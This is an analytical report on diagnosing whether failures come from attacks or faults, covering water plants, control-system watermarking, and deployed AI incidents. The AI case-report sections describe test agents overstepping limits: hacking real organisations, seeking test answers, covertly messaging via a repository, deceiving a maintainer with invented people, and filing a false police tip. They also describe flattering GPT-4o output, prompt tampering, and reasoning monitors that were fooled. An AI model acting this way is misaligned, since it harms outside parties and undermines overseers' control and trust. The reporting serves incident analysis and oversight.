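According to *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021), someone briefly accessed the Florida plant's system remotely at 8:00 a.m. on 5 February 2021. This caused no concern because supervisors often did the same. At 1:30 p.m. an operator saw on screen that a remote user was raising the level of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls the water's acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately lowered it again.

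The sheriff announced an attack three days later. On 11 February, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), attributed the change to "unidentified cyber actors" who had probably exploited poor password security and an outdated version of Windows.

Doubts about this account became widely known in April 2023, more than two years later. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident, had told a conference that it was a "non-event". He said the FBI had concluded that no attack happened and that the employee had probably caused the change by banging on the keyboard. The FBI was more cautious in its own statement, reported in Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar’s water supply never happened, official says* (2023), saying it had not been "able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. The sheriff's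 office said its investigation was still open.

A typing error is plausible. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* recounts an early suggestion from WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information. Someone authorised might have meant to change 100 to 111 but left the two old zeros in place, which gives 11,100. That would explain the number but not the operator's report of a second user on the screen.

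No evidence has settled the case. The FBI may have failed to confirm an intrusion because there wasn't one, or because the records were too poor to show it. A later version of CISA's advisory still says that cyber actors gained unauthorised access, but adds that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion.

Meanwhile, Idaho National Laboratory worked on a programme that helps energy companies decide whether an anomaly has a malicious cause. The laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) relied on public accounts and accepted the first diagnosis, that Oldsmar had been attacked. It listed 23 observable signs of the attack and judged that 20 of the 21 signs preceding the change in dose were easy to notice. If there was no intruder, a plant that learns from this list may mistake ordinary remote access for an attack. Officials also cited Oldsmar when arguing for cybersecurity funding and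 regulation, and Braithwaite said neighbouring city managers thanked him because their budget requests had become easy to win.

Water utilities do face real attacks, and recent ones have been on a larger scale. In July 2026, WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* reported that hackers had targeted more than 30 municipal systems in the state, in some cases cutting communication between the controls and the equipment. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a count by the think tank CSIS, which lists 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. The FBI said some intrusions caused flooding at facilities and drops in water pressure, according to Lyngaas's *Why US water systems are vulnerable to foreign cyberattacks*.

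A utility that loses contact with a pump could reasonably suspect a broken radio link. When 30 utilities lose contact in the same period, independent failures are a very unlikely explanation, though a faulty update from a shared supplier might still be the cause. Comparing reports across sites therefore gives operators evidence that no site has on its own. The attacks also make sabotage a more likely explanation for the next unexplained failure, even before any investigation, so an operator who became cautious about suspecting an attack after the Illinois case may now need less of that caution.

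### A Bayesian network for floodgates

Chockalingam et al. designed a tool for operators who must decide immediately whether an attack or a technical failure caused a problem. In their example, a floodgate's sensor reports the wrong water level, and the operator discovers the error by checking a physical scale. Replacing the sensor would fix a technical failure, but after an attack it would not close the attacker's route into the system. The tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities, and it applies Bayes' rule to the evidence the operator enters.

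The network starts with eight conditions at the site. Five make an attack more likely: easy physical access, easy network access, no integrity check on the sensor's data, software in the sensor, and missing firmware updates. The other three make a failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and an exposed location. The operator then adds test results, such as whether the sensor works after cleaning or whether a second sensor is also wrong.

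Eight yes-or-no conditions have 256 combinations, far too many to ask experts about one by one. The network instead assumes that the conditions act separately:

P(attack) = [1 − ∏(1 − vᵢ)] × ∏(1 − dⱼ).

Each vᵢ is the probability that one of the attack conditions present would by itself make an attack the cause, with one extra term for anything missing from the list. Each dⱼ is the probability that one of the failure conditions present would rule out an attack as the cause. The calculation needs only nine such probabilities. With all five attack conditions and no failure conditions, the probability of an attack is 0.97. The published results imply that poor maintenance multiplies this by about 0.25, reducing it to 0.24. Missing shielding multiplies it by about 0.39 and an exposed location by about 0.25, so with all three the probability falls to 0.02.

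The nine numbers are averages of expert opinions. Specialists said that Dutch water infrastructure had suffered few attacks or none, and the records of attacks and failures were too sensitive to share. Chockalingam et al. therefore asked ten people with experience in the safety or security of these systems, five in a workshop and five by questionnaire.

That makes the 0.97 hard to believe. In a sector with hardly any known attacks, most wrong readings should come from failures, even when an attacker could easily reach the sensor. The formula leaves only 3% for every failure that the three listed conditions don't cover, such as a manufacturing defect. The network has also never run on a real floodgate, only on two invented scenarios, where it gave the expected answers. It may be most useful as a list of simple tests to carry out before deciding. If cleaning the sensor restores correct readings,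 for instance, most operators wouldn't need a probability.

### Adding a secret signal

A second method tests whether the readings are live. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed it in 2009, the year before Stuxnet came to light, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*. Standard monitoring predicts each reading from the plant's earlier behaviour and raises an alarm when the reading differs too much from the prediction. Mo and Sinopoli showed that in some plants this alarm eventually goes off no more often during a replay than in normal operation, because the replayed readings were normal when the attacker recorded them.

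Their remedy, now called physical watermarking, is to add a small random signal to the commands that control the plant. Only the operator knows the signal, and live sensors should reflect it. Suppose a pump speeds up or slows down slightly each minute according to a secret coin toss, sₖ = +1 or −1. The sensor's deviation from its usual level is then

yₖ = 0.2sₖ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The operator multiplies each yₖ by the matching sₖ and averages the results. The average should be near 0.2 if the readings are live and near 0 if they are a recording, because old readings have no connection with today's coin tosses. With a cut-off of 0.1, 100 readings give a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of about 16% each. With 400 readings, both fall to about 2%.

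A stronger signal would work faster but disturb the plant more. In Mo and Sinopoli's analysis, the loss in control performance is proportional to the signal's variance.

Watermarking would probably have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop of false readings if the secret signal had been added to the commands and checked outside the infected controllers. Stuxnet's code sat between the controller's normal program and the equipment, so a modified version could have read the signal and added its expected effect to the false readings.

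A failed check doesn't prove an attack. A stuck valve would also stop the plant from responding, and a broken sensor might report the same value whatever the pump did. A frozen reading suggests a fault, though Stuxnet's second version also froze readings. Readings that show realistic noise but no response suggest a replay, provided someone has confirmed that the pump and valves moved.

### Physical laws and AI models

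Both methods rely on an independent standard for what the readings should be, which many AI systems lack. For a water tank, that standard is conservation of mass. If 10 cubic metres a minute flow in and 8 flow out, and the water's surface covers 100 square metres, the level must rise by 2 centimetres a minute. If the level sensor shows no change, the operator can tell, without knowing anything about attackers, that at least one of the three measurements is wrong or the tank is leaking.

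The hypothetical bank has no comparable law for fraud. It can check that the money leaving one account equals the money arriving in another, but the sums balance whether or not the payment was honest. The correct label depends on what the customer intended, which the bank learns late or never. Some AI systems are easier to check. Forecasts of electricity demand can be compared with actual demand within hours, and code written by a model can be run against tests with known results.

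A reference set is the nearest AI counterpart to a known test signal, but it normally checks the model, not the live performance figures that staff see. The bank could come closer to watermarking by mixing a secret, random number of invented fraudulent payments into each day's traffic, with safeguards to stop any real transfer. If the dashboard's daily counts did not track that number, somebody might be feeding the dashboard old figures, or a data feed might have stalled. Like a reference set, this method would do little to reveal poisoned training data.

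Checking readings against physical laws can reveal that they are inconsistent, but not whether someone made them so deliberately, and it helps only if the attacker cannot falsify every measurement. At Natanz, the attackers corrupted the pressure readings that operators and alarms both relied on, and the sound of the rotors was one of the few independent signals left. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports that at Oldsmar, alarms that measured the water's acidity would have alerted staff even if the operator had noticed nothing. Plant officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. The bank's fraud system has no such delay, because the money from an instant transfer it wrongly allows may be gone within seconds.

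## Case reports from deployed AI systems

Chatbots have no physical gauge like a floodgate's water-level scale, and in the 2025 cases below, the developers learned of the problems largely from users.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The postmortem explicitly denies that Anthropic deliberately lowered quality at busy times, which suggests that some users suspected this.

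The engineers found three separate faults, all in the software and servers that run the models. One of them began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. After a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

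On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. An outsider could reasonably have taken this for tampering, since Souly and colleagues trained their backdoored models to write gibberish. Anthropic does not say whether its engineers considered an attack.

The remaining fault affected how Claude picks each token. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration, and they added a workaround. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But it had also been masking a deeper bug, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which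 operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. For example, if a fault cuts accuracy from 90% to 70% on 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about one point. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change.

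On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the setting that had caused the stray characters. It corrected the routing two days later, a month after that fault began. It observed the token bug on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but they withdrew the code there too, which was a sensible precaution. It remains unclear whether the bug ever affected Sonnet 4.

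Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status log, confirms when the company told customers about the problem and when it considered the problem solved. Anthropic is the only source for the percentages. Customers had one independent check, because Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. On those platforms, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4's requests, and the other two faults did not occur. A customer who sent enough identical questions to Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon could have found that only Anthropic's service had got worse, which would have suggested a problem with the servers rather than the model.

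### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Some outsiders suspected that the flattery came from the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompt and compared it with the one in use after OpenAI withdrew the update, and he found changes that could have explained the flattery (Fortune, 2025). However, OpenAI had edited the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery while it prepared to withdraw the update, so the changes he found may have been part of the fix.

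OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a post that Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* called "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users got more balanced answers once OpenAI restored the old version, so the update was clearly responsible, but this does not show which part of it caused the problem.

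The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, as would be expected with flattery. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update based on the users' reactions.

OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and finished about a day later. Anthropic took much longer to find its faults. OpenAI's problem was easier because the change was in the model that everyone used, and the company had just made one large update that it could suspect. OpenAI has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected few people to notice.

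Poisoned feedback could have had the same effect, but OpenAI reports nothing of the kind, and ordinary users' tastes are explanation enough.

### Hostile users and unapproved instructions

Users deliberately manipulated Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system. Users could influence Tay by talking to it, without breaking in, and some of its worst posts were phrases they had told it to repeat.

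In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Within two days, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had circumvented xAI's review process, and the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's brief censorship of some sources in February.

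xAI's statement gave neither a name nor a motive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether this was sabotage by an employee, a stolen login or somebody who thought that the company would want the change. Nor did xAI clarify whether the same edit explained Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll, as The Decoder (2025) noted. The remedy was to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, require further checks on edits and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions in future, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

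Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. xAI said the faulty code made Grok echo X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours before the company removed it. Microsoft had attributed similar behavior by Tay to an attack. In both cases, users supplied hateful text and the developer had left a way for it to shape the chatbot's replies. The main difference is that Tay's users were trying to corrupt it, while most of the people whose posts Grok echoed were probably not trying to influence it.

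### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous AI agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but said it could have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. In either case, a hostile person would have been in charge. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

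The agents belonged to OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, and that the models had gone looking for the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so the company had diagnosed an unintended model action as an attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a software repository as a message board, and also found agents reaching the internet when they should not have, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board. They traced the activity to a test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the repository stopped working. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level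 control of it, according to OpenAI's technical report, although an outage under heavy load would normally suggest an ordinary fault. They took the repository offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

In June, the responders identified the source of the activity but underestimated the danger. This is an easy mistake because suspicious activity from a firm's own test seems less alarming than the same activity from a stranger.

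The two companies needed each other's records to work out what had happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had exposed OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert pointed OpenAI to further unusual activity by its test agents, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been weaker evidence, since a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. The correct diagnosis came seven days after the intrusion ended.

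Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It would have needed to do this whoever was responsible, so the wrong diagnosis did not spoil its response. But Hugging Face could not shut down the source. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July.

The investigators at Hugging Face also had a smaller problem of the same kind when they tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

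Outsiders can trust this reconstruction more than most because two companies with different interests found matching evidence. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, were brought in to assess how the models had behaved. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

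### Intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the second day had found its three intrusions, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything, so they had no symptom to explain, and all the evidence in these cases came from the intruder's side.

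The search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked some runs with internet access. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it regarded the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, and Claude wrote in its reasoning that the systems it encountered were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's written reasoning.

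Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it could not find a single root cause in their training.

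This method has no equivalent for human attackers, because an investigator cannot replay a gang's decisions. Reading an agent's reasoning is less reliable than replaying its decisions. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

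Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, in which one of its models broke into another company's system during a test. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent company that ran the test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls the same event "an autonomous attack". Neither description is wrong, since Meta was explaining how the model got online and the senator was describing what it did there.

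*20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) collects reports that Irregular also ran tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered real systems. The shared supplier is a better explanation for these incidents than a coordinated campaign, which an investigator who saw only the victims' logs might have suspected.

The UK AI Security Institute had a related incident without any misconfiguration, because it had deliberately given its test agents internet access. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges in late July. In the most serious, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. A stranger recognised the code as malware, without needing to know that the contributor was a machine, and publicly warned the maintainers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution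 (2026) reported that the institute declared a security incident.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

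The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so nobody could misdiagnose it. A detective who read it would probably have suspected a hoaxer or a mistaken witness, since nothing in the text pointed to a software test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that they then located the submission in the website's records. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

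Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

Outsiders can use the police records to confirm this case, but they have less evidence for the other incidents in Anthropic's October report. Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Willison quotes a New York Times report in which two unnamed sources said that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and officials did not process them. An official who noticed these forms might have attributed them to a confused applicant, a broken website or someone probing the system.

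### Gaps in the public record

Case reports are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs, because undetected attacks go unreported and firms record some attacks as drift by mistake. The accidental intrusions provide rare evidence about undetected attacks, because the intruder kept logs and contacted the victims. Both organisations that Anthropic reached in July had missed the intrusion, and a criminal who got in the same way would not have told them. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if victims noticed half of such intrusions, there would be a one-in-four chance that both went unnoticed.

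Developers also choose which incidents to publish. Google learned in July 2026 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google reasoned that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. The table compares the delays.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer's role became public |
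|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude's first three known intrusions | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude's fourth known intrusion | January | August | 9 September |
| Gemini's three intrusions | May | July | 18 September |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

OpenAI quickly disclosed its part in an intrusion that the victim had already announced, but outsiders had to uncover some of its agents' other activity. In September, three independent researchers reported an undisclosed attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and found unauthorised edits, heavy traffic and hundreds of thousands of data queries from OpenAI's agents. Popular websites get plenty of automated traffic,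 so these visits could have passed for ordinary crawling for months.

The organisation that failed usually writes the account, and its choice of explanation affects who takes the blame. An "unauthorized modification" puts the blame on an individual, a supplier's misconfiguration puts it on another company, and a model's honest mistake reflects better on its developer than recklessness would. Admissions that make the organisation look worse are more credible. OpenAI acknowledged that it had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o and, after the Hugging Face intrusion, that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended means. Anthropic replaced its July explanation with a less flattering one.

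Public incident databases inherit these problems and can add new errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has two entries with the same date that appear to describe the same event. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the Meta model modified the other company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries to estimate how often such incidents happen would probably count this one twice.

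## What firms and financial supervisors report

Financial supervisors have mostly published surveys, workshop reports and warnings about AI, rather than detailed accounts of incidents. They repeatedly raise concerns that firms know too little about how their AI systems work and that many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Together, these concerns suggest that a firm could mistake an attack for degradation, or the reverse, and that its mistake could harm other firms. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the two concerns.

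### The official claim about opacity

In 2025, Canadian authorities and the Global Risk Institute ran a forum called FIFAI II, and more than 50 experts attended its October workshop on financial stability. According to OSFI's report on the workshop, it is hard to diagnose what went wrong with AI agents because "replicating the decision pathways is virtually impossible", and errors compound when several agents work on one task. The report also warns that poor monitoring makes it easier for attackers to manipulate or contaminate data. But it treats errors and attacks as separate risks and does not claim that they are hard to tell apart.

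The workshop's description, "virtually impossible", is too strong for a developer with full records. Anthropic's re-runs of the Mythos 5 intrusion revealed the model's tendencies, although they did not repeat the original decisions exactly. The description fits a bank that rents an agent better, because the bank may have neither the old version of the agent nor the supplier's records.

The forum's first workshop, in May 2025, polled its 56 participants on the sector's most acute AI-related security challenges. OSFI reports that 17% chose "difficulty attributing AI cyber incidents", compared with 71% for social engineering. Attribution usually means identifying the attacker, so the poll does not measure how many participants expected trouble telling an attack from a fault. The workshop also concluded that suppliers' secrecy complicates validation, which means checking that a model works as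 intended. A bank that cannot properly validate a model has a poor baseline for judging its later behaviour.

The forum's final report, from March 2026, adds that firms often don't know how their suppliers trained a model, what data they used or which other companies contributed to it. OSFI presents these as the views of individual participants, not as regulators' guidance.

Supervisors also have trouble identifying AI incidents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) explains that many authorities collect data on cyber incidents or operational failures, but that it can be hard to pick out the events involving AI. Definitions of AI also vary between countries,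 and most of the data collection is voluntary for firms. To calculate how often firms confuse attacks with faults, a supervisor would need a list of AI incidents and the confirmed cause of each. Without that data, the official case rests on expert judgement.

### What UK firms know about their AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 46% of respondents reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* gives the sample as 118 firms, three quarters of which used AI, and describes the 46% as a share of those users, which would be about 41 of 88 firms.

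Each firm gave one answer covering all its AI, so a bank that fully understood its own scoring model but knew little about its rented language model could reasonably have answered "partial". The figure therefore does not show which systems firms would struggle to diagnose.

The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), distinguished AI that firms had developed themselves from third-party AI. According to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their own AI, but only 24% did for third-party AI. For third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey.

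The table below adds figures from Financial Institutions News. A high-materiality system is one that a firm rates as especially important to its business.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Share of systems rated high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79%, including other computing services |

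The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between the years. Because the wording also changed, these figures don't show whether understanding has improved.

The number of high-materiality systems rose even though their share fell from 16% to 7%, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, with most of the additions rated less important. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so percentages of systems mainly reflect a few large users. The 24% is a percentage of firms, not systems, so multiplying it by the 53% would not give the share of important systems that firms understand.

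Deep knowledge is also different from the ability to diagnose an incident. A customer without deep knowledge can still learn of a silent update if the supplier reports the change, but a contract or an annual security certificate would not reveal it.

DIGIT reports that 94% of firms completing the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Without ongoing monitoring, a bank may have no reliable earlier figures to compare with current ones. Wraight reports that the most common governance problem was applying firms' usual rules for checking models to models from suppliers, which 54% found difficult. These results are self-reported, and a firm that does not know what its monitoring misses may overrate it.

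### A shared flaw that looks local

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, has become more concerned about common suppliers. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that recent advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and deepening connections through shared technologies and providers. It also cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control. In February, members of the Bank's AI consortium had already identified dependence on suppliers as a possible source of correlated risk, according to the Bank's minutes.

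Suppose the hypothetical bank's supplier serves 19 other banks, and a new version of its language model releases too many stopped payments. The supplier introduces the version gradually, so the banks' miss rates rise in different weeks. One bank has just launched an app, another has acquired new customers and a third has retrained its scoring model, so each has a plausible local explanation. If 2% of such alarms come from attacks, each is right to consider an attack unlikely. The banks retrain their scoring models, which leaves the faulty language model in place. If an attacker had poisoned the supplier's model, this retraining would still leave the attacker a way into all 20 systems.

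Canadian workshop participants worried about the related problem of shared training data. OSFI's October report notes that language models trained on similar data are more likely to fail together. Two banks with different suppliers could therefore share a flaw if both suppliers trained their models on the same contaminated documents. The banks would be even less likely to suspect a common cause if neither knew where its supplier got the data.

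A common fault has affected many firms at once before. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. OSFI's final report cites an estimated loss of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the US by revenue), excluding Microsoft.

But CrowdStrike's customers were unlikely to mistake the problem for local drift, because their computers stopped working within hours of one another and many showed the same error screen. A model that makes slightly worse decisions gives no such signal. The August 2025 faults in Claude are a closer parallel because they looked like ordinary variation at first. However, they did not involve banks mistaking a supplier's fault for their own drift, and neither case involved poisoning.

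### Shutting down a common supplier

UK Finance, a trade body, warns that an attack on a common provider or a supplier's "precautionary shutdown of a shared service" could disrupt several firms at once. The shutdown would be just as disruptive if the suspicion behind it turned out to be wrong.

Suppliers could often suspect an attack when there is none. The linked-accounts sign left a 14% chance of an attack, so a supplier that shut down whenever it saw evidence that weak would be wrong about six times in seven. If Anthropic had mistaken the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's output for tampering and withdrawn the model, customers would have lost a service because of a configuration error.

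Switching suppliers is not always a quick solution. Canadian participants pointed out that there are few suppliers and that customers may find it hard to leave the one they have. Suppose three suppliers of equal size serve a market and one closes. If its customers split evenly between the other two, demand on each rises by 50%. They may not have the capacity, particularly if all the customers move at once.

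The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, is a partial precedent for this route. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* from December 2026. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

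The site owners acted before they had evidence of a widespread attack, as an AI supplier might. But they were responding to real flaws, and limiting access may have helped to prevent the feared attacks. Each organisation also chose to restrict its own service, whereas a central supplier that shut down would make that choice for its customers.

### Loss of confidence while the cause is unknown

A technical problem can also become a financial one. Oakes, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, explained in a speech to bankers how an outage can disrupt payments and prevent firms from posting collateral, the assets they pledge to secure what they owe. Firms may also miss margin calls, demands for more collateral after prices move. Customers may then lose confidence and withdraw money, leaving the firm less able to withstand another shock.

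Uncertainty about the cause could make this worse. If a bank's payment system starts approving the wrong transactions, customers will want to know whether someone has taken control of it, and the bank cannot honestly rule that out until it has a diagnosis. A customer can move £10,000 to another bank at almost no cost, so even a small chance of losing access to the money may be enough reason to move it. Deposit insurance reduces the fear of permanent loss, but it doesn't help a customer who needs to pay rent during the outage.

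OSFI's final report on FIFAI II warns that deepfakes and automated accounts could spread false claims about a bank's solvency. Participants at the October workshop were also concerned about AI agents that manage companies' cash, because they may respond more actively than people to news, rumours and interest rates. If many agents withdrew deposits from a bank after the same report of a suspected attack, the bank would have less time to find the cause.

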